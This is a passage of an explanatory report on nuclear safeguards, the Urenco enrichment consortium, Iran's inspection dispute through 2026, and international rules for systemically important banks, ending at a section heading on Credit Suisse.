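Measurements in North Korea revealed a discrepancy in the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not allow inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion, but laboratory analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

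North Korea suspended that notice one day before it was due to take effect, and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea withdrew, claiming that only one day of the old notice remained. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy more than a decade earlier, but neither talks nor sanctions stopped the programme.

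These cases led to the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA Board approved in 1997 to supplement the ordinary agreements. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) therefore treat the years before 1991 as a separate stage in the history of safeguards. A state with a protocol must also tell the IAEA about its fuel research, manufacture of nuclear equipment, exports of listed equipment and the buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors get access to more places, often at a day's notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to remove completely. The IAEA also compares declarations with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments.

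The protocol lets the IAEA draw broader conclusions about a country's nuclear material. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in the early 2020s the agency could conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 countries. It had not finished evaluating another 60 countries with a protocol, so it vouched only for the material they had declared. It could reach only the same limited conclusion for 45 countries without a protocol. States choose whether to accept a protocol, which is a serious weakness because a government planning to cheat has the best reason to refuse.

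An earlier failure involved exports. In 1974 India, which never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group extended its controls to equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Its members also agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not just the item for sale.

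Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share a set of guidelines, which each government applies through its own export licences. These controls slow down a state that needs foreign parts. But the members can agree by consensus to make exceptions, as they did in 2008 when they allowed civil nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. Countries that had given up the option of a bomb in exchange for such trade then had reason to question what they had gained.

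### Iran after the strikes

Iran has stayed in the treaty, and inspectors measured its stock of enriched uranium for years. They also found uranium traces at undeclared sites. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because it had not explained the traces. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June.

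The IAEA halted its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June. This account comes from Director General Rafael Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak printed in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. The two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September. The Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran then came back into force. Iran declared the deal over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against it.

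A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were again among the targets. In September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The Express Tribune (2026) reports the vote as 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Russia and China have vetoes in the Council.

By mid-November inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant, which they visited in September (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first strikes. They were due there on 13 June 2025, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is (Libnanews, *Iran*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA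 to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). A few days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met.

The most worrying gap is in monitoring Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. Grossi said in November 2026 that the agency had been unable to track Iran's stocks continuously for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

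Iran denies seeking a bomb, and the failure to find the material is not evidence that Iran has used it for weapons. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and Grossi saw no sign in October 2026 that Iran was trying to repair the sites. So the attacks probably reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, while leaving outsiders far less certain about the uranium it already had.

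Supporters of preventive action can fairly answer that years of inspections had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 60%. Its neighbours had good information, but that information was increasingly alarming. But an attack that ends inspections makes the next decision harder, because governments then have to guess whether a hidden stock has been made into a weapon. Other states may also conclude that allowing inspections does not protect them from attack, whereas having a bomb might.

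### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. More than sixty years later there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. No state other than the recognised five has tested a nuclear weapon while it was a party.

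The treaty is only partly responsible for states' nuclear restraint. The states most willing to sign were often those that did not want a bomb, so a low rate of cheating partly reflects who joined. Sweden had largely abandoned its own weapons work by the time it signed in 1968. South Africa secretly built six bombs outside the treaty and dismantled them before joining in 1991. Its improved security and approaching political change probably mattered more than the treaty's terms.

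American alliances explain much of why more countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built them, but the United States had promised to protect them, and they had strong reasons not to endanger that promise. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for defence, to stop work toward a weapon. Taiwan had already ratified the treaty by then, but it stopped largely because of American pressure.

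Cost is a weaker explanation, because North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, paid for a bomb when its rulers wanted one badly enough. Still, enrichment plants and reactors are expensive, and many small states could not build them without help. Coercion has a mixed record. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then turned to a secret enrichment effort, which inspectors found ten years later. But Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States.

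The best argument for the treaty is that it makes these other pressures work better. A state that fears its neighbour's nuclear programme has an incentive to start its own, and inspections can calm that fear if the neighbour has nothing to hide. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear material, years before either joined the NPT, which suggests that inspections mattered more than membership. The treaty offers the same reassurance to states that could never arrange inspections with each rival separately. It also gives exporters a common condition for sales, and allies and enemies a clear violation to cite if a state breaks the rules.

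Alliances have probably done more than the treaty to keep rich, capable countries from building nuclear weapons. But without inspections, the United States would have found it harder to know which allies needed pressure, and those allies would have had less reason to trust one another. Researchers can't measure how much difference the NPT made because they can't observe the last sixty years without it.

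### The 2026 Review Conference and the end of New START

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The parties last agreed on a document in 2010.

A major obstacle to agreement was a sentence in the final draft stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, said other sections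 also posed difficulties, and he never put the text to a decision. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. All three failures involved such disputes, over a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, a Ukrainian power plant under Russian occupation in 2022, and Iran in 2026. Since a final document needs unanimity, one determined government can block it, so failure is little evidence of what the other 190 want. The treaty remains in force without a final document because its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

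Still, delegates had already removed much of the draft's substance to try to reach agreement. They cut a statement of concern about North Korea's weapons and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Even if the conference had adopted the draft, it would have placed few demands on those two countries, which have the most nuclear weapons.

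New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let them inspect each other's forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the size of the two largest arsenals. In November President Trump said he would discuss nuclear disarmament on a visit to China, but that promise does not set a limit or provide for inspections.

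### Unequal by design

The treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons because they tested them early enough. They alone decide how much of their civil nuclear industry the IAEA may inspect. Their voluntary agreements also let them withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the IAEA's findings for 2024. Each of the five can block any amendment to the treaty. A non-nuclear state that joined in 1970 immediately gave up the option of building a bomb, in exchange for a promise about disarmament that is still unfulfilled.

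The weapon states can point to deep cuts since the mid-1980s, when the world had around 70,000 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025. But the big cuts came mostly from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still held 90% of the remaining warheads. Now that New START has expired and some arsenals are growing, the other parties have good grounds to say that the five weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain.

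The argument for accepting an unequal treaty is that abandoning it would leave the five nuclear-weapon states with their weapons and probably lead more countries to build their own. If each holder has a 5% chance of misusing its weapons, as in the earlier invented example, the chance of at least one misuse rises from 37% with nine holders to 72% with 25. Countries without bombs get most of the benefit of preventing this spread, because they would otherwise have to live beside newly armed neighbours or pay for weapons themselves.

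That is a strong argument against more nuclear states, but it does not justify the existing ones keeping thousands of warheads or exempting their civil plants from the checks that everyone else accepts. The five weapon states could place all their civil reactors and enrichment plants under permanent inspection without giving up any weapons or revealing how to make them.

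## Urenco: three countries running uranium enrichment together

In 1970, the year the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to run their uranium enrichment as one business, which went further than having national plants under inspection. The business, Urenco, now has more than 30% of the world market. It is a rare working example of joint control over a technology that can be used to make bombs, but in the 1970s an employee of a Dutch subcontractor took Urenco's designs to Pakistan.

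### The same machines for fuel and for bombs

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90% (Kobayashi, 2026, *The Iranian Nuclear Development Issue*). To raise the share, operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast in a centrifuge. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge raises the share very little, so the gas passes through a long series of them, called a cascade.

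An operator who wants weapons material can feed reactor-grade gas back through the same machines or connect them differently. Most of the effort is already over by then. Engineers measure it in separative work units. If a plant turns *F* kg of feed into *P* kg of product and *W* kg of waste, the work is:

*P*·*V*(*p*) + *W*·*V*(*w*) − *F*·*V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

Here *p*, *w* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 193 separative work units and 218 kg of natural uranium.

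| Enriched to | Typical use | Uranium still to process, per kg of 90% product | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Power reactors | 27 kg | 74% |
| 20% | Research reactors | 4.6 kg | 92% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 1 kg | 100% |

The early stages of enrichment take the most work because they handle the most material. The three governments planned to start with a capacity of 350,000 units a year, enough to produce about 65 significant quantities a year if they had used all of it for weapons.

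### A committee in which every government has a veto

Urenco began partly as a reaction to another American monopoly. Kobayashi writes that the United States was the only supplier of enriched uranium in the Western bloc, which gave it influence over other countries' nuclear energy. The three European governments wanted their own source and hoped to share the cost. Working together also let them watch one another.

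In December 1969 the British government described the plan to Parliament (Hansard, 1969). One joint company, based in Britain, would own and run the plants, and another, based in West Germany, would design and build them. The first plants would be at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. West Germany would therefore share the technology without hosting either plant. The Soviet Union feared West German access to nuclear weapons.

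The governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the company today, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third. But the treaty gives the power over sensitive decisions to a Joint Committee of the three governments, not to the shareholders. Each government has one representative with one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The treaty's text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), requires the committee's approval to:

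- send centrifuge information outside the three countries, or license anyone to use it there;
- export equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries;
- choose the site of a major new plant;
- change the make-up of the joint companies, which includes any sale of shares, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

The committee also settles questions about safeguards and secrecy. The companies must obey its directives, but it stays out of daily operations. At the 10% refusal rate in the earlier example, three governments with vetoes would block 27% of needed actions. That would be intolerable for routine repairs but may be acceptable for exports of bomb-relevant technology.

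The treaty also gives the partners reasons to stay. The joint companies must try to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even if that means building more capacity, so no partner needs its own plant to guard against a shortage. A partner may leave on one year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, safeguards and weapons stay in force until the partners agree on replacements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no similar rules that continue to bind a state after it leaves.

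The committee can't physically stop a government from seizing the plant on its own soil. Lilienthal's board accepted the same risk in 1946, when it proposed spreading international plants among countries. Urenco's partners were close allies, and two of them relied on American protection instead of nuclear weapons of their own, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that a similar committee would restrain rivals.

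### Britain's request for submarine fuel

A recent British request shows that the treaty places few limits on the one partner with nuclear weapons. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had asked it to help make fuel for military reactors. British submarines use weapons-grade uranium, and Britain has depended on the United States for it since 1962.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains why the other partners have no clear treaty right to refuse. The treaty bars the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention submarines. It also bars the partners from using centrifuges commercially outside Urenco, but a separate military plant would not be commercial.

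The partner governments could still block the supply by telling their representatives to vote against the sale. The machines come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owns equally with the French company Orano. The Dutch cabinet instead told its parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. Germany had made no public statement when the International Panel on Fissile Materials wrote about the project in July, and the panel expected it to go ahead.

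If it does, Britain will need to show that none of the material goes into warheads, since it has promised not to make new material for weapons. Outside verification could help, but the Joint Committee's unanimity rule doesn't require it.

### Supplying a plant as a black box

A country can host an enrichment plant without learning how to build another. Under a "black box" arrangement, the supplier makes and installs the centrifuges, and only its cleared staff may open or repair them. The host's workers can put gas in and measure what comes out, but they do not see the design. Kobayashi quotes the Washington Institute, an American think tank, which cites Urenco's plant in the United States as an example of foreign control and operation.

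New treaties extended the Almelo conditions to the United States in 1992 and France in 2005. France's enrichment plant also uses ETC centrifuges. Even so, the host government has some access to information about the technology. Urenco says the American treaty was needed so that classified information about the plant could enter the United States.

Black-box supply is most useful against secret copying. Inspectors can watch a plant they know about, but a host that understands the centrifuges may build a secret plant elsewhere, as Iraq did with another enrichment method. Black-box supply protects less against open seizure. A government could expel the foreign staff and keep enriching until enough centrifuges broke down, though it would struggle to replace them without the design.

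### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. His security clearance was limited, but in late 1974 the firm sent him to the Almelo plant for about two weeks to help translate German documents on a newer centrifuge. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister.

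A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported him. In October 1975 the firm moved Khan away from sensitive work, but that December he left for Pakistan with designs and lists of the companies that made the parts. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow his activities.

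Pakistan based its enrichment programme on Khan's designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. From the late 1980s, a network he ran also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's first centrifuge model descended from a Dutch design.

The Joint Committee's rules did nothing to prevent this. They required three governments to approve any transfer of centrifuge information, but Khan took the information without approval, and a veto can't stop theft by someone who already has access.

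Sharing probably made the theft more damaging. The German documents were at Almelo because the partners were pooling their work, and Pakistan later built machines from both Dutch and German designs. Britain and West Germany also had to rely on Dutch officials and companies to decide whom to trust.

But a purely Dutch programme could easily have leaked too. Khan worked for a Dutch firm, and the Dutch design was enough for Pakistan to start with. The Netherlands was already developing centrifuges before the treaty, so it would probably have needed similar subcontractors even without partners.

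Whether sharing increased the chance of a leak depends on what the three countries would have done otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that each country's programme has an independent 5% chance of leaking its designs. The chance that at least one leaks is then about 14%, whether the three work together or separately, but a thief in a pooled programme may get all three countries' designs. If only one country had developed centrifuges and the other two had bought fuel from it, the chance would have been 5%, but the buyers would again have depended on a single supplier.

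National control has a poor record too. Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea drew on Pakistan's programme, which no foreign committee supervised. Pakistan's government said he acted without its approval, though many outsiders doubt this. On this evidence, sharing among three countries gave a thief more to take, but it is much less clear that sharing made theft more likely.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

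Another way to limit the spread of enrichment is to assure countries that they can get fuel without enriching uranium themselves. The IAEA owns a fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium stored at a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan. The bank opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes, about enough for the first load of one large power reactor. A country that is meeting its safeguards obligations can buy from the bank at market prices if political or other unusual events cut off its normal supply.

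No country appears to have drawn on the bank. The ordinary fuel market has usually worked well, so countries have had little need of a reserve. Like insurance, the bank can be worth having even if it is never used. But it is hard to find a country that gave up plans for an enrichment plant because of the bank. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, eight years before the bank opened.

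Several developing countries distrusted the idea from the start because they worried about depending on a few suppliers and losing their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Iran had reasons for this distrust. Before its 1979 revolution, it had bought an indirect stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but it never received the uranium it believed it was owed. The United States also cut off fuel for Tehran's research reactor. A neutral reserve addresses part of this worry, but it doesn't help with a government that wants enrichment for prestige or to keep the option of building a bomb.

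### Proposals for a consortium with Iran

A regional version of Urenco came up in negotiations between the United States and Iran in 2025, when the United States was demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium and Iran was refusing. Responsible Statecraft reports that Iran suggested a joint plant on Iranian soil with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. This would let Iran's neighbours see more of the programme and let Iran keep enriching uranium at home.

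Kobayashi describes a proposal, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that June, to put the plant in Oman. Iran would develop and make the centrifuges, Saudi Arabia would prepare the uranium and store the fuel, and the Emirates would host the headquarters. The consortium, not Iran, would choose which centrifuge model to use. Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium during the transition.

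Under this arrangement, sealing the machines in black boxes, as Urenco does, would hide their design from Iran's neighbours but not from Iran, which already knew how to build centrifuges. The *Bulletin* plan would also let Iran keep making them. The Washington Institute concluded that a consortium was no panacea, because Iran could still turn its knowledge to military use.

Kobayashi also doubts that the region has enough demand for enriched uranium. Urenco's partners had a growing market and all wanted to depend less on the United States. Among the countries in these proposals, only Iran and the Emirates had nuclear power plants. Still, a consortium's members might reasonably pay for an unprofitable plant if it reduces the risk of war.

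In November 2025, after the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, Mohammad Javad Zarif, a former Iranian vice president, presented a wider scheme with mutual inspections, open to any Middle Eastern state that renounced nuclear weapons. It did not specify which states would join or which part of the work each would do.

Where to enrich uranium remained the main dispute in 2026. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said in February that "zero enrichment can never be accepted by us", according to Reuters' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building*. At talks in Geneva on 26 February, two days before the war began, Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it on a limited scale. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, reports that Iran refused an American offer of free reactor fuel. She finds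 this unsurprising because Washington had left the 2015 nuclear deal and joined the 2025 attacks during negotiations. She also judges that Iran's offer was too loose to effectively prevent it from building a bomb.

In March the United States proposed an enrichment consortium with Iran, the Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The Irish Times' *Why Trump’s rehashed 15-point Iran plan will not appease Tehran* (2026) reports that an outside manager would run it, enrichment would stop at 3.67%, and the plant would be in the region but outside Iran. Iran would have a share in the fuel but not the plant on its own soil that it had demanded.

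These proposals had not produced a consortium by late November 2026, and negotiations had shifted to Iran's own uranium and plants. In September Iran offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60% and send it to a third party, according to The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). As in 1946, the two sides disagreed about who should act first. Iran wanted attacks and the American blockade to end before it reopened the Strait of Hormuz, while the United States wanted the strait opened first.

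An unconfirmed Al Arabiya report from November said Washington would now accept 3.67% enrichment on Iranian soil, with inspectors returning (Weiss, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, 2026). On 20 November Araqchi said that enriched uranium must not leave Iran (The Times of Israel, *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium*, 2026). This conflicts with the transfer reportedly on offer in September, but Iran could still dilute the uranium at home. A deal on those terms would give Iran a national plant under outside inspection, without partners who could veto its decisions.

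## Rules for banks whose failure would harm the world economy

Bank supervisors share control more loosely than the three governments behind Urenco. They agree on common standards, and each country enforces them on its own banks, without a foreign veto or international inspectors. Most of the rules for the biggest banks were written after September 2008, when one American firm collapsed and another nearly did. The losses reached countries whose supervisors had no authority over either firm.

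### How Lehman and AIG spread their losses

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, ended its 2007 financial year with about $30 of assets for each dollar of its shareholders' money. If those assets had lost little more than 3% of their value, the shareholders would have been wiped out. Many of the assets were property loans and mortgage securities, which were losing value, and Lehman paid for them largely with short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. When enough lenders refused, Lehman ran out of cash. It filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with $639 billion of assets, the largest bankruptcy in American history.

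The Reserve Primary Fund, which many savers treated like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. That was little more than 1% of its portfolio, but the day after Lehman failed, the fund's shares fell below the one dollar that savers expected to get back. Investors then withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds, including some that had never lent to Lehman. Companies relied on these funds for short-term loans to pay wages and suppliers, and that credit began to shrink. The US Treasury stopped the run by guaranteeing investors' money.

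AIG, an American insurer, had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities to banks in the United States and Europe. As the securities fell in value, the contracts obliged AIG to hand over more cash as collateral than it had. If AIG had failed, those banks would have lost their protection just when they needed it. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in exchange for nearly 80% of the company.

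National supervisors had each watched only part of these firms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission monitored Lehman as a group, while a British regulator supervised its London business. Lehman's New York head office collected the group's cash at the end of each day, so when it went bankrupt, the London business had almost no money to operate with. American state regulators oversaw AIG's insurance companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly dealt with savings banks, was formally responsible for the whole group, although AIG's most dangerous unit traded derivatives in London and Connecticut.

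Thousands of institutions held American mortgage risk in 2008, but spreading it among them did little to protect the system. They had bought similar securities and lent to one another, so a single shock hit them together. Like the five parties in the earlier example, they shared a weakness, and no supervisor was responsible for measuring it.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, drafts international standards for banks. The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 in response to the financial crisis, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). Its members include finance ministries, central banks and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The FSB monitors how countries carry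 out the reforms that followed the crisis. Each November, it also publishes a list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy.

Neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee can make binding law. FSB members make a political commitment to adopt its recommendations, and it publishes reviews of their progress. The Basel Committee grades countries on how closely their laws match its standards, and has announced that it made the grading system clearer (Basel Committee, 2025). In 2014 the Committee rated the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, but no penalty followed. By contrast, an adverse report from the IAEA can reach the UN Security Council.

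National authorities make the standards binding. After the FSB published its 2026 list, France's bank supervisor told BNP Paribas, the country's largest bank, that it would need an extra capital buffer of 2% from January 2028 (Boursorama, *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR*, 2026). The US Federal Reserve sets the buffers using its own formula, which usually gives a higher figure than the international one.

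Governments have reasons to follow the standards even without a treaty. If a country ignored them, supervisors in other countries could refuse to license its banks' branches, and lenders might charge those banks more. But these pressures are weakest on the countries with the largest financial markets, because few other countries could exclude their banks without hurting themselves.

### Scoring the damage a failure would do

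The Basel Committee scores each bank by its share of the activity of a large sample that includes the world's 75 biggest banks. For each indicator, such as total lending and other exposures, the formula is:

Score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* groups the indicators into five categories and gives each a weight of 20%. A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the sample's total, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A bank with 4% of the sample's exposures, or about €4.5 trillion at the end of 2024, therefore scores 400 for size. The scores below are for an invented bank.

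| Category | What the indicators measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 400 |
| Cross-border activity | Money owed to and by the bank outside its home country | 350 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading | 500 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | 300 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets and trading securities | 450 |

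The five scores add up to 2,000, so the average is 400. A bank that scores at least 130 goes on the list automatically, though supervisors can add a bank with a lower score. The committee divides scores from 130 upward into 100-point buckets. A score of 400 falls in the bucket from 330 to 429, which carries a surcharge of 2%.

The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. An ordinary business loan may count in full, while a loan to a very safe government may count as zero. If the hypothetical bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its 2% surcharge is $20 billion. Every bank under the Basel standards must also meet a 4.5% minimum and a 2.5% general buffer, so this one would need $90 billion in all.

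A bank can meet the surcharge only with common equity, which is essentially shareholders' money. Equity absorbs losses while the bank is still operating, whereas a bank that fails to repay its lenders is in default. If the bank falls short of the surcharge, the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* requires it to agree on a recovery plan with its supervisor and limits its dividends until it complies. This kind of reserve suits banks because their losses are in money, which may not be true of the harm an AI developer could cause.

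"Substitutability" measures how hard it would be for other banks to take over the failed bank's services. The committee caps this category at 500 points because it found that the category affected banks that dominate payments and custody, the safekeeping of clients' assets, more than intended. If the invented bank's true figure were 900, its average without the cap would be 480, and it would owe a surcharge of 2.5%, or $25 billion. The cap helps the banks whose services would be hardest to replace, which is odd for a rule about the damage a bank's failure would do.

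The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is. A cautious bank and a reckless one with the same score get the same surcharge. The reasoning is that a bank whose failure would do five times as much damage as another's should hold enough extra capital to make its failure one-fifth as likely. National supervisors can separately demand more capital from a reckless bank.

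A more serious weakness is that each score measures a bank's share of the sample's total. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives business, no score would change, even though the system might be more dangerous. The list therefore ranks banks against one another without showing whether together they hold too much risk.

Supervisors may adjust a bank's score in exceptional cases. To guard against national favouritism, the rules require stronger evidence from a bank's home supervisor when it argues for a lower surcharge than when it argues for a higher one. The reverse applies to foreign supervisors. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision after consulting the committee.

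### The list of November 2026

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It has 29 banks, the same ones as in 2025.

| Surcharge | Score | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 530–629 | None |
| 2.5% | 430–529 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 2.0% | 330–429 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 1.5% | 230–329 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
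| 1.0% | 130–229 | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up from 1.5% to 2%, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from 1.5% to 1%. The new buffers take effect in January 2028 (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). BNP Paribas should have little trouble meeting the higher buffer. In September 2026 it reported common equity of 12.91% of its risk-weighted assets, which it described as well above its requirements.

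Size alone does not determine a bank's bucket. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China has about 73% more assets than JPMorgan, according to an S&P ranking in Finance.ua's *Найбільші банки світу у 2026 році* (2026), but is in a lower bucket.

The committee leaves the top bucket empty to discourage banks from growing into it. If one does, the committee will add a bucket above it with a 4.5% surcharge. JPMorgan is one bucket below the empty one and has evidently decided that its size is worth its current surcharge.

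### Making investors pay for a failure

Extra equity makes failure less likely, but a large bank can still fail. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) therefore sets out further requirements for the banks it lists. They must have enough loss-absorbing capacity, keep plans for an orderly failure, known as living wills, and meet higher risk-management standards.

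Loss-absorbing capacity consists of equity and bonds that authorities can cancel or turn into shares. The minimum has been 18% of risk-weighted assets for most listed banks since 2022. If a bank with $100 billion of equity and $90 billion of such bonds loses $120 billion, the loss uses up all the equity and $20 billion of the bonds. The authorities turn the other $70 billion of bonds into shares, and the bank reopens with new owners and $70 billion of equity. Depositors lose nothing, and taxpayers need not supply the capital.

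A global bank has subsidiaries under many different laws, so supervisors from its main countries meet in a crisis management group and prepare a plan in advance. For many banks the plan has roughly these steps:

1. Over a weekend, the home country's authority declares that the parent company is failing and takes control of it.
2. It cancels the old shares and turns the parent's loss-absorbing bonds into new ones.
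3. The parent uses the capital to cover losses in its subsidiaries, wherever they are.
4. The subsidiaries open as usual on Monday, and foreign supervisors leave them alone.
5. New managers sell or close the parts of the group that caused the trouble.

The fourth step requires foreign supervisors to trust the home country. A supervisor in New York or London may fear that the parent will keep its money for customers at home, as happened to Lehman's London business in 2008. Seizing local assets early is safest for that supervisor, but the plan collapses if several supervisors do it. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described for states. The FSB partly addresses it by making large subsidiaries hold much of their loss-absorbing capacity in advance, so that they depend less on promised support.

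The supervisors in these groups share information and plans, but they do not have joint control. Each can still act alone under its own law.

### Credit Suisse in March 2023

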